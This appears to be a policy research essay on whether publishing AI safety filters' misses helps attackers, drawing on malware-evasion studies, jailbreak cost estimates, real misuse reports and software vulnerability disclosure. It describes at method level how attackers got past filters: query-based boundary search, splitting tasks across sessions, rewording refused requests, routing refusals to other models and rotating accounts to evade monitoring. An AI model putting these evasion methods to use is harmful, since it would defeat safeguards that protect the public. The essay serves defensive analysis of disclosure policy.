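Earlier experiments that Košťál and Jureček review suggest that practising on a public model can be counterproductive. One program learned to evade the EMBER detector 53.84% of the time but evaded commercial products only 2.31% on average, while random changes evaded the same products 11.65% of the time. In another experiment, a trained program cut the typical number of products that detected a file from 54 to 26 out of 65, but random changes cut it to 16.

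Commercial products can still be easy to evade. When tested directly against two top-rated ones, MalwareTotal, one of the five programs, evaded them 92.63% and 98.52% of the time. An attacker who can test the product itself doesn't need a public model, which may be a poor guide to the product's weaknesses anyway.

An attack built against one detector is more likely to work on another when the two use similar models and training data, according to *Phantomware* (2026). *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a transfer success rate of up to 52.9% between two quite different models. That figure counts every wrong verdict, and the target already misclassified about 11.8% of files before the attack. The experiment is also weak evidence about commercial products, because both models were small research models and the surrogate, the model used to develop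 the attack, had been trained on the target's verdicts.

### Several layers and frequent updates

Developers of commercial products can reply that these studies mostly attack a single fixed model. CrowdStrike describes antivirus products that combine signatures of known malware, lists of approved and blocked files, online lookups and machine learning. Developers also update their products as they discover new malware, but PDFrate's creators never retrained the model that Šrndić and Laskov attacked.

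EMBER2024's challenge set partly supports this reply. At least five products later detected each file, so evasions lose some of their value over time. But every file had first evaded about 70 products, most of which already combined several methods, and an attacker can do a lot of damage before the products are updated.

Extra layers of detection also help less when one layer determines whether the next one runs. Google's servers checked a page only if Chrome's built-in filter flagged it as suspicious, so a page that fooled the filter also avoided the servers' check.

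Gmail had a similar weakness. It uses a model called Magika to identify an attachment's type and choose a suitable malware scanner. Google had published Magika, and Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues found that the public version was identical to Gmail's (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025). They could make Magika mistake a file's type in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes. With Google's permission, they got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. Gmail's other defenses made this harder, so they had to choose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed.

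Nasr and colleagues then measured how much the attack depended on having an exact copy of the model. Changing ten bytes worked 90% of the time against the public version of Magika, but 35% of the time against a version with the same design that was trained separately. An attacker could make up most of the difference by training many surrogate models. Scrambling part of each file with a secret key before the model processed it was a stronger defence. Even an attacker who used 512 surrogate models and changed 50 bytes then succeeded only 20% of the time.

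Google now uses this defence in Gmail and keeps a different version of Magika public. Nasr and colleagues published the code for the defence but withheld the code for the attack. They conclude that the public model no longer gives attackers an advantage against Gmail's version. The secret key doesn't stop an attacker from testing files directly on the private model. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, direct testing worked better than transferring evasions from a surrogate model.

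## What attackers of deployed AI safeguards have needed

Attackers can test a public chatbot's filter directly, so a published benchmark helps them only if it saves them time or money or lowers their risk of losing their accounts.

### The cost of getting past a filter

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports getting past two leading filters using only yes-or-no feedback. This took about 660,000 queries and $330 for Anthropic's filter, and about 800,000 queries and $210 for OpenAI's. Each query cost at most a twentieth of a cent, so the 500 queries that fifty published pairs saved in the linear-filter example would be worth at most 25 cents.

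Expert time cost much more than the queries. The Institute spent months developing the method and withheld some of its details. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The tests ran on accounts exempt from bans, and an ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many blocked requests. Both companies have since added defences against this attack, so repeating it may cost more now.

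People working by hand had previously spent over 3,700 hours on Anthropic's filter and found only one fully successful attack. Experts have needed far less time to break most systems. Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that no leading model was immune. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. In April 2026, the Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS.

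Costs also vary widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI (July 2026), put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5, under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000, if one exists at all, for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who wants something that all four models could provide has little reason to study the strongest filters, whether or not a benchmark is available.

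For FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took most of their attack techniques from published papers, public code and online forums. They usually adapted these techniques because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely. If they are right, the wording of a published miss may soon lose its value to attackers, while the pattern behind a group of misses could stay useful for longer.

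Experience in choosing among known techniques also made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of 500 combinations picked by an experienced tester.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the filter's answers, because these cost too much to run on a large scale. The $14,000 figure is therefore weak evidence about what a patient expert could do. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its tests of GPT-5.5, although the Institute had found one in April. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness in between, or the best filters may now resist known tricks much better than they resist an attacker who keeps adjusting.

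Attackers who do adjust may not need detailed feedback. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in October that an automated search that saw the filter's probabilities succeeded on 5 of 50 requests against Jev, a commercial filter, while a search that saw only its decisions succeeded on 4. Against GPT-6 Astra acting as a filter, the two searches succeeded on 11 and 14 of 50, respectively. These differences are small enough to be chance. The search could also make only eight queries per request, too few to show the large reduction in queries that score feedback can bring in a long search.

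This research used published benchmarks as a source of harmful requests. Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench, a public collection, and Timm and colleagues based some of their 360 requests on an earlier dataset. Both teams needed many requests to calculate success rates, whereas an attacker with a particular goal already has a request to try.

### What real offenders did

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them often got around Anthropic's safeguards without needing to know where a filter's decision boundary lay.

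Many attackers disguised or divided their work. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets hid what its software was for and spread its requests over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the purpose. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests for help with malware, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller tasks. The operator of a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording. Tests of single prompts miss much of this misuse.

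Other offenders switched models. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher gained little. A platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

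That platform's developer also kept the closest thing in these cases to a boundary benchmark, a set of prompts that Claude normally rejects. Before releasing a new version of the software, the developer ran the prompts through it, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. A public list of requests that Claude blocks could have served the same purpose, but the developer could easily collect such requests by using Claude.

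The report doesn't mention a published safety benchmark in any of its cases of cyber operations, influence operations, conventional weapons or virus research. This is only weak evidence that attackers don't use them. Anthropic can see what people send to Claude but not what they read beforehand, and an attacker who used a benchmark to avoid detection might not appear in the report at all. The cases also come from a single company, which chose them because they were unusual.

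### Fable 5's suspension and published policy

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the safeguards and make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. The government lifted the restriction on June 30, and access returned the next day.

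Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed about how serious the problem was. CNAS wrote during the suspension that Anthropic had called it a potential narrow jailbreak, while the administration stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including two from competitors, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

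After restoring access, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber filter is meant to block. It divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test security, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
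| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though some false positives will occur |

The list gives dozens of examples of where Anthropic wants the policy line to be. It doesn't include labelled test items, filter scores or thresholds, so it doesn't reveal the exact decision boundary. Similarly, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out information that could help attackers, and the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details of current protections for the same reason.

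Where this policy draws the line depends partly on what other companies release. A request to find a certain kind of flaw counts as high-risk while only Fable 5 can find it, and as low-risk once other widely available models can too. The correct label for a benchmark item could therefore change even if Anthropic changed neither the filter nor the written policy.

There is little evidence about whether the list has helped attackers. It appeared after Amazon's report and after a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5 through unusual prompting. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic denied the hacker had got past its safety systems. Anthropic said in its September report that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5, but the report covers only the first weeks after publication, and criminals could use less protected models instead. Neither that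 report nor Anthropic's posts about the filter compare attempts to evade it before and after the list appeared.

### How a safety margin works

Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's filter to block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin moves the decision boundary to the harmless side of the policy line.

Suppose experts could rate the risk of every request from 0 to 1, and the policy forbids anything rated 0.6 or higher. A filter with a margin might start blocking at 0.4. If an attacker makes requests look 0.1 less risky, a request rated 0.45 will get through, but the policy allows that request anyway. To get a forbidden request through, the attacker has to make it look more than 0.2 less risky. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the margin or slightly beyond it. It classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, including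 Amazon's.

The margin also makes boundary pairs less useful to attackers. If a minimal pair straddles the policy line, with one request rated 0.58 and the other 0.62, the filter blocks both, and an attacker who checks the pair has wasted two queries. A pair rated 0.39 and 0.41 does reveal where the filter starts blocking, but both requests are harmless. Among published examples, only forbidden requests that the filter rates far too low would still help an attacker. The margin doesn't protect against those, because a filter that rates a forbidden request at 0.03 will allow it whether blocking starts at 0.4 or 0.6.

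This protection also makes models less useful to legitimate users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. A less capable model answered the blocked requests instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes an update that cut these switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

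Anthropic says the updated filter still generally catches harmful requests and research that could serve harmful ends, but gives no miss rates. Professional biologists still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work, because the filter blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design.

To narrow the margin, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the filter on new examples. Similarly, in the political-persuasion study, benign examples close to the line reduced over-refusal. Knowing the line in more detail can therefore help legitimate users considerably, but Anthropic gained that knowledge without publishing a benchmark.

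A developer might avoid a wide margin by hiding the filter's decisions. Anthropic briefly tried this with a set of Fable 5 safeguards outside cybersecurity and biology. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It then apologised for the choice and made the safeguards visible. Users now learn when the filter has blocked them, so attackers get yes-or-no feedback from each attempt.

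### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute over Amazon's report showed that companies and governments had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
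|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even an expert's work |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

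The four scores add up to a total that determines the level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the total is too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show why capability gain matters. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious, because it would have given attackers a new capability. A jailbreak that produces the same result today is only CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

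This approach favours Anthropic's view of the June dispute, since weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. It is still reasonable, because a jailbreak does little extra harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the result depends on which tools the assessor compares the model with. A developer assessing its own model has an incentive to find a tool that does just as well, so outsiders would need to repeat the comparison.

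The discoverability score means publishing a jailbreak can make it more severe. A technique that scores zero while a trusted reporter keeps it secret gets the full score once it is public.

Anthropic designed the scale for jailbreaks, but it also helps in judging what a boundary benchmark might reveal to attackers. Suppose a benchmark includes 80 harmful cyber requests that a named filter allows. All 80 are easy to find and take almost no skill to use. If each is a separate mistake, and a free model would answer them anyway, attackers gain no capability and publication does little harm. The danger is much greater if the requests share a pattern that works on new requests, and if the model behind the filter can do things that no other available model can. A benchmark's owner could check both points before deciding what to publish.

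CNAS proposes a similar assessment with different criteria. One of them, diffusion, considers how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, and it distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a working prompt. That distinction is useful for benchmarks because it may take skill to exploit a description of the type of request a filter misses, whereas anyone can copy a published prompt. Anthropic's draft covers this less directly, with separate scores for finding a technique and using it.

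### Monitoring across many requests

The UK AI Security Institute doubts that better filters alone would stop its attack. It recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a search that needs hundreds of thousands of queries is much easier to notice than any single query. Under such monitoring, an attacker's main reason to avoid queries is the risk that the developer notices them. Published examples that replace some of those queries can then be worth far more to the attacker than the few cents they save in fees.

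Suppose each blocked request has a 1% chance of leading to a ban, independently of the others. In the linear-filter example, an attacker with the fifty published pairs needed about 250 fewer blocked requests. The chance of making 250 blocked requests without a ban is 0.99²⁵⁰, about 8%. An attacker who checks both halves of each published pair makes fifty blocked requests, one per pair, and has about a 61% chance of avoiding a ban.

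The same fifty pairs barely help an attacker who wants to map the whole boundary. That search would still involve about 4,750 blocked requests, and the attacker would have practically no chance of completing it on one account. Published examples therefore help most when the attacker needs only a little more information than the benchmark provides.

A published example of a harmful request that the filter misses is even more useful to an attacker, because the developer has no block to count. The attacker may still be caught later. Anthropic also analyses past conversations for signs of misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse found by its automated safeguards and investigators.

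Monitoring is less effective when attackers can spread their requests over many accounts. Anthropic's September report describes a fake-news operation in Bangladesh that rotated through 29 accounts. Other offenders used stolen access keys, which mixed their requests with those of the keys' owners. One reseller relayed tens of thousands of messages within days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. The developer of the virologists' platform returned within days of being banned.

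A ban does little harm to attackers who can replace their accounts this easily, so they gain less from avoiding one. Published examples would be more useful to an attacker who has only one account or whose access depends on a verified identity.

Publication can also help developers monitor for attacks, because they can search their traffic for the benchmark's items and close variations of them. Many matches will come from researchers running the test, but an account that tries only the harmful items the developer's filter is known to miss would deserve a closer look.

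## What vulnerability disclosure achieved, and where filters differ from software

People who find security flaws in ordinary software face a similar decision. Publishing a flaw warns users and pressures the software's maker, but it also shows attackers where to look. Researchers have argued about this for decades and measured some of the effects of publishing.

### Three ways to handle a flaw

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details of a flaw immediately, even if the vendor (the company that makes the software) has no patch ready. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after an agreed delay, called the embargo. Under non-disclosure, the finder never publishes.

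*Lessons Learned* (Stewart and Cross, 2013) summarises the dispute between the first two camps. Supporters of full disclosure say it lets users protect themselves immediately and stops vendors from ignoring a report or dismissing it as hypothetical. Supporters of coordinated disclosure say that full disclosure can lead to more attacks, and that vendors should have time to prepare an update before a flaw is made public. People who find a flaw can also keep it secret and sell it. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) puts the market value of a new flaw at between $5,000 and $250,000.

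Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has acted as a go-between for people who report vulnerabilities and the vendors affected. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how it takes in reports, arranges fixes with every affected vendor and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. This process prevents any single vendor from suppressing a finding indefinitely.

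Embargoes vary in length. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized a 90-day deadline. Since July 2025, it has also announced which product is affected and when the deadline expires within about a week of reporting each flaw, without giving technical details.

The length of the delay before publication changes how vendors behave. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body, such as CERT/CC, that chooses how long to protect a vendor from publication. In an early version of the model, setting a deadline works better than either secrecy or instant disclosure, and the public body can shorten the deadline to make the vendor deliver a patch sooner.

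### Do vendors patch faster under pressure?

The evidence that publication speeds up patches is mixed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, cite earlier work in which Arora, Telang and two colleagues used records from CERT/CC and a public database. They concluded that early disclosure led vendors to release patches earlier, and that vendors were faster when CERT/CC made the disclosure.

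The blog Shape of Code (2016) used data from that work to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and questioned the belief that public disclosure makes vendors patch faster. Both readings could be right, because the plot doesn't adjust for differences between flaws. Finders may be more likely to go public when a vendor is slow or unresponsive, so publicly disclosed flaws could take longer to patch even if publicity speeds up each repair.

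### What happens to attacks

Arora and colleagues measured attacks using 14 honeypots, decoy computers that no legitimate user has a reason to contact. They recorded traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and found attempts to exploit only 44 of 328 randomly chosen flaws.

The simplest comparison in the paper found that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that patching an already public flaw removed 0.48. But the calculation contains a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, and the paper counts this as a rise of 1.96. With the subtraction done correctly throughout, publishing a flaw adds about 0.27 attacks a day and patching a public one makes almost no difference. Even the 0.27 depends heavily on the first period, when attacks on secret flaws averaged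 2.38 a day with a standard error of 2.22.

Arora and colleagues' other analyses also show more attacks on published flaws than on secret ones, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The analyses differ on patches. One that compares each flaw with itself over time finds 0.17 more attacks a day once a public flaw has a patch. Another, which also accounts for the time since publication and patching, finds far fewer.

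A patch can encourage attacks because it shows attackers what the vendor changed before many users have installed it. On average, the first attack came 16 days after a vulnerability was published when a patch came out at the same time, and 40 days after when there was no patch. Attackers can move faster with working exploit code. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that honeypots detected attacks on a Fortinet product within six days of the release of exploit code for it.

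Bilge and Dumitras studied zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before anyone discloses them. They searched records of files downloaded by 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files linked to known flaws, and checked whether any had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as zero-days. Attackers had used them for 312 days on average before disclosure, and in one case for about 30 months.

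After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The largest multiples are less informative than they look because they start from small numbers, as most of the earlier attacks had hit only a few computers. Vendors also tend to release patches on or soon after the day of disclosure, so the study can't separate the effects of the announcement and the patch. It does show that attackers may already be using a secret flaw, and that many more join in once it is public.

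Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws handled through a more limited process. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms, which Bhattacharya's summary dates to 2006 and 2007. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham explain on LSE's business blog that attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working, so an earlier end suggests that defenders protected themselves sooner.

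This is compatible with the other two studies, which found more attacks after publication. Those studies compared the same kind of flaw before and after it became public, while Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of making it public. Publication can greatly increase attacks even if warning the vendor first changes mainly their timing. A benchmark owner can learn more from the before-and-after studies when deciding whether to publish a filter's misses at all, and more from Mitra and Ransbotham when deciding whether to tell the developer before publishing.

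Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when researchers reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched defenders. A benchmark that reveals 80 misses on one day could cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Computer security experts often say there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warns that loose lips sink ships. In 2004, the law professor Peter Swire proposed a model of when each is right. As summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The last column of this table applies the model to filters.

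| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Possible example for a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | Harmless requests that the filter wrongly blocks |
| Military | High | Low | Misses that the developer already knows about but can't yet fix |
| Information sharing | High | High | Misses that the developer doesn't know about and could fix |
| Public domain | Low | Low | An overall score for a filter that nobody uses any more |

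Swire argued that secrecy works best against a first attack. Soldiers who don't know about a hidden trap may get only one chance to find it, but a hacker can test the same program thousands of times. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), he wrote that computer security is often different because attackers make many attempts, learn from each one, and tell each other what they learned.

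On the mailing list where Swire shared the paper, one critic, Barry Fitzgerald, said that it oversimplified both sides, since supporters of free software demand openness only for programs that people distribute. By that principle, a company that releases a filter for others to run owes its users more information than one that keeps the filter on its own servers. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but called its model only semi-mathematical, because it ranks each factor as high or low without using numbers.

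AI filters have Swire's three features to different degrees. Secrecy alone would not have stopped the UK AI Security Institute's attack, which learned from hundreds of thousands of cheap queries. But secrecy protects a filter better against an ordinary user who loses an account after a few dozen blocked requests, because that user is closer to the soldier with one chance.

Swire's model also implies that it matters who runs a filter. Disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can contact only the friendly ones, and no central authority can make them all act. When one company hosts a filter for all its users, a researcher can report a weakness to the company privately, and the company can change the filter for everyone. In this respect a hosted filter resembles Swire's military case more than open-source software. The remaining argument for publication is that the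 company might otherwise do nothing.

### Why lessons from software may not carry over

In February 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing its largest GPT-2 language model because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security. Critics of the delay used arguments from the same field, saying that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

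Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned both sides against assuming that what works for software will work for AI research. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a vendor can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users can install it over the internet. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system.

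Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often resemble the lock problem because it exploits the way people live. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

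Their conclusion applies less directly to a filter's mistakes. A miss is an error in a computer system, and the developer can retrain the filter, which may be as easy as repairing other software. But if the miss lets someone obtain instructions for a weapon, retraining won't take those instructions back, and the harm may be as hard to reverse as in the fields that Shevlane and Dafoe worried about.

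Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps attackers of intermediate ability, the range they call a "Goldilocks zone". Very capable attackers could have discovered the same thing themselves, and the least capable can't use it. The zone is wider when the published material takes little skill to use, as with a harmful request that a filter allows.

Researchers often defend a publication by saying someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence and suggest asking what the whole field should decide. A single list of 80 misses may add little to what attackers can find elsewhere. If every benchmark published such a list for every new filter, attackers would have a regularly updated guide to the weakest ones.

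### Applying these conditions to filters

Whether disclosure helps therefore depends on how well and how quickly defenders can respond, and on what attackers would have learned anyway. These factors differ between a hosted filter and one that anyone can download.

| Question | Ordinary software | Hosted filter | Downloadable filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer fix the flaw? | Usually, and completely | Usually, but often with more false positives | Only in a new version |
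| How fast? | Often within weeks | Varies, and developers disagree | Varies, and operators then have to update |
| Does the fix cover similar inputs? | Usually | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Do all users get it at once? | No | Yes, if the company replaces the old version everywhere | No, and old copies keep working |
| Would attackers have found the flaw anyway? | Often | Often, but testing may cost them their accounts | Very often, because they can test in private |

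Developers can block almost any particular request once they know about it, but have more trouble blocking every request of the same kind. CNAS notes that a filter learns its decision boundary from examples and that no model generalises perfectly, so some part of the boundary will always be exploitable. Hardening can still make attacks much rarer. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours against a new set of defences without finding a universal jailbreak. The Institute published its automated attack the next month.

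A software patch normally has little effect on people who use the program as intended, but retraining a filter moves its decision boundary, which can block harmless requests too. This happened when Anthropic repaired Fable 5's cyber filter. A developer may therefore have good reason to leave a minor miss unfixed, and a public list of misses would then stay useful to attackers for longer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides could be right about different flaws. Developers can quickly train a filter to recognise one trick, but they may need much longer to train it to tell a dangerous chemistry question from an ordinary one.

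A filter that learns to block a published request may still allow rewordings of it. Suppose a developer retrains a filter on 80 published misses, confirms that it now blocks all 80, and then tests five new rewordings of each. If the filter allows 100 of these 400 rewordings, an attacker who rewords a published request would succeed about once in four tries. PDFrate had a similar weakness after training on one expected attack. Different inputs can also exploit the same software flaw, but a programmer who corrects the faulty line of code usually stops all of them.

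Fixes reach users faster with hosted filters than with software that users must patch themselves. In Arora and colleagues' study, patches were useful to attackers partly because so many people were slow to install them. When a company updates a hosted filter, all its users move to the new version unless the company keeps the old one in service. Warning the developer first should therefore help more with a hosted filter than it did in Mitra and Ransbotham's data, where firms still had to protect themselves one by one. But if the same request gets past three companies' filters and only one company receives the warning, publishing the request after that company's fix still exposes the other two.

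Downloadable filters lack this advantage. Their developers can publish a better version but can't withdraw the old one from the businesses that already run it, and may not know who those businesses are. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, adds that anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and the original developer doesn't control the resulting versions. A developer's reporting channel therefore can't protect everyone who uses the filter.

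Secrecy also achieves less for a downloadable filter, because attackers can run any benchmark on their own copy. In Swire's terms, such a filter has many operators, and nobody can contact only the friendly ones. Both points favour telling the public, at least once a better version exists. An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't need to know what the filter misses, because they can leave out any separate filter. Those at risk from publication are businesses that use the downloaded filter to protect their own services.

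### Why item-level failures resemble unpatched flaws

A useful entry in a list of software flaws gives the product, the affected version and what makes it fail. Item-level results for a named filter contain the same information if the items are also public. An attacker can pick a harmful request that the filter missed, send it, and reasonably expect an answer until the developer fixes the flaw.

Labelled items alone are closer to a set of tests for any product, because someone still has to run them on a particular filter to find its failures.

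With a hosted filter, that step costs little money but could get the attacker's account banned. In the earlier example, a filter blocks 920 of a benchmark's 1,000 harmful items. Testing them all would cost at most 50 cents at the prices the Institute paid. But if each blocked request has a 1% chance of leading to a ban, the chance of testing all 1,000 on one account without a ban is about 1 in 10,000. Publishing the 80 misses would let an attacker learn them without taking that risk.

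A patched software flaw usually stays patched in later versions, and users can check a public record to see which versions are safe. But companies can change a hosted filter without announcing it, so a published prompt that the filter missed may stop working within days, or start working again after retraining. A benchmark owner who wants to publish old misses safely has to retest them shortly beforehand.

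### Where researchers can report AI flaws

Coordinated disclosure requires someone at the company to receive the report. In *From bugs to bypasses*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) broadly supported programmes that invite outsiders to report ways past AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that they described bounty and disclosure programmes and drew on AISI's experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

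According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, fix known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left open how public the programmes should be and how companies should handle attacks that transfer between models.

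According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, by August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both pay bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them.

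Anthropic's cyber programme, set up after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, is much more open. It covers jailbreaks of that model's cyber safeguards. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyber than about biological weapons because it came under more outside pressure, not because the risks differ. But the risks could justify some of the contrast, because defenders can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds but may have no comparable remedy for a dangerous pathogen.

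Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any flaw-reporting programmes they have. Google relies on feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside its products, neither of which has room to describe a jailbreak method. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

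Two government bodies, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), privately test Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and help the companies fix what they find, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it, which would show whether a jailbreak reported to one company reaches the others.

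FLARE-AI is the most direct link to software vulnerability disclosure. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and three other universities released the open-source tool in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process for coordinating fixes. The project is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

### The argument over confidentiality

Developers have a strong reason to keep jailbreaks secret at first, because criminals could use a published one before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and say nobody can safely post a powerful jailbreak on social media. They object to secrecy with no end date. Software researchers traditionally accepted an embargo of a few months and could warn other affected companies privately in the meantime.

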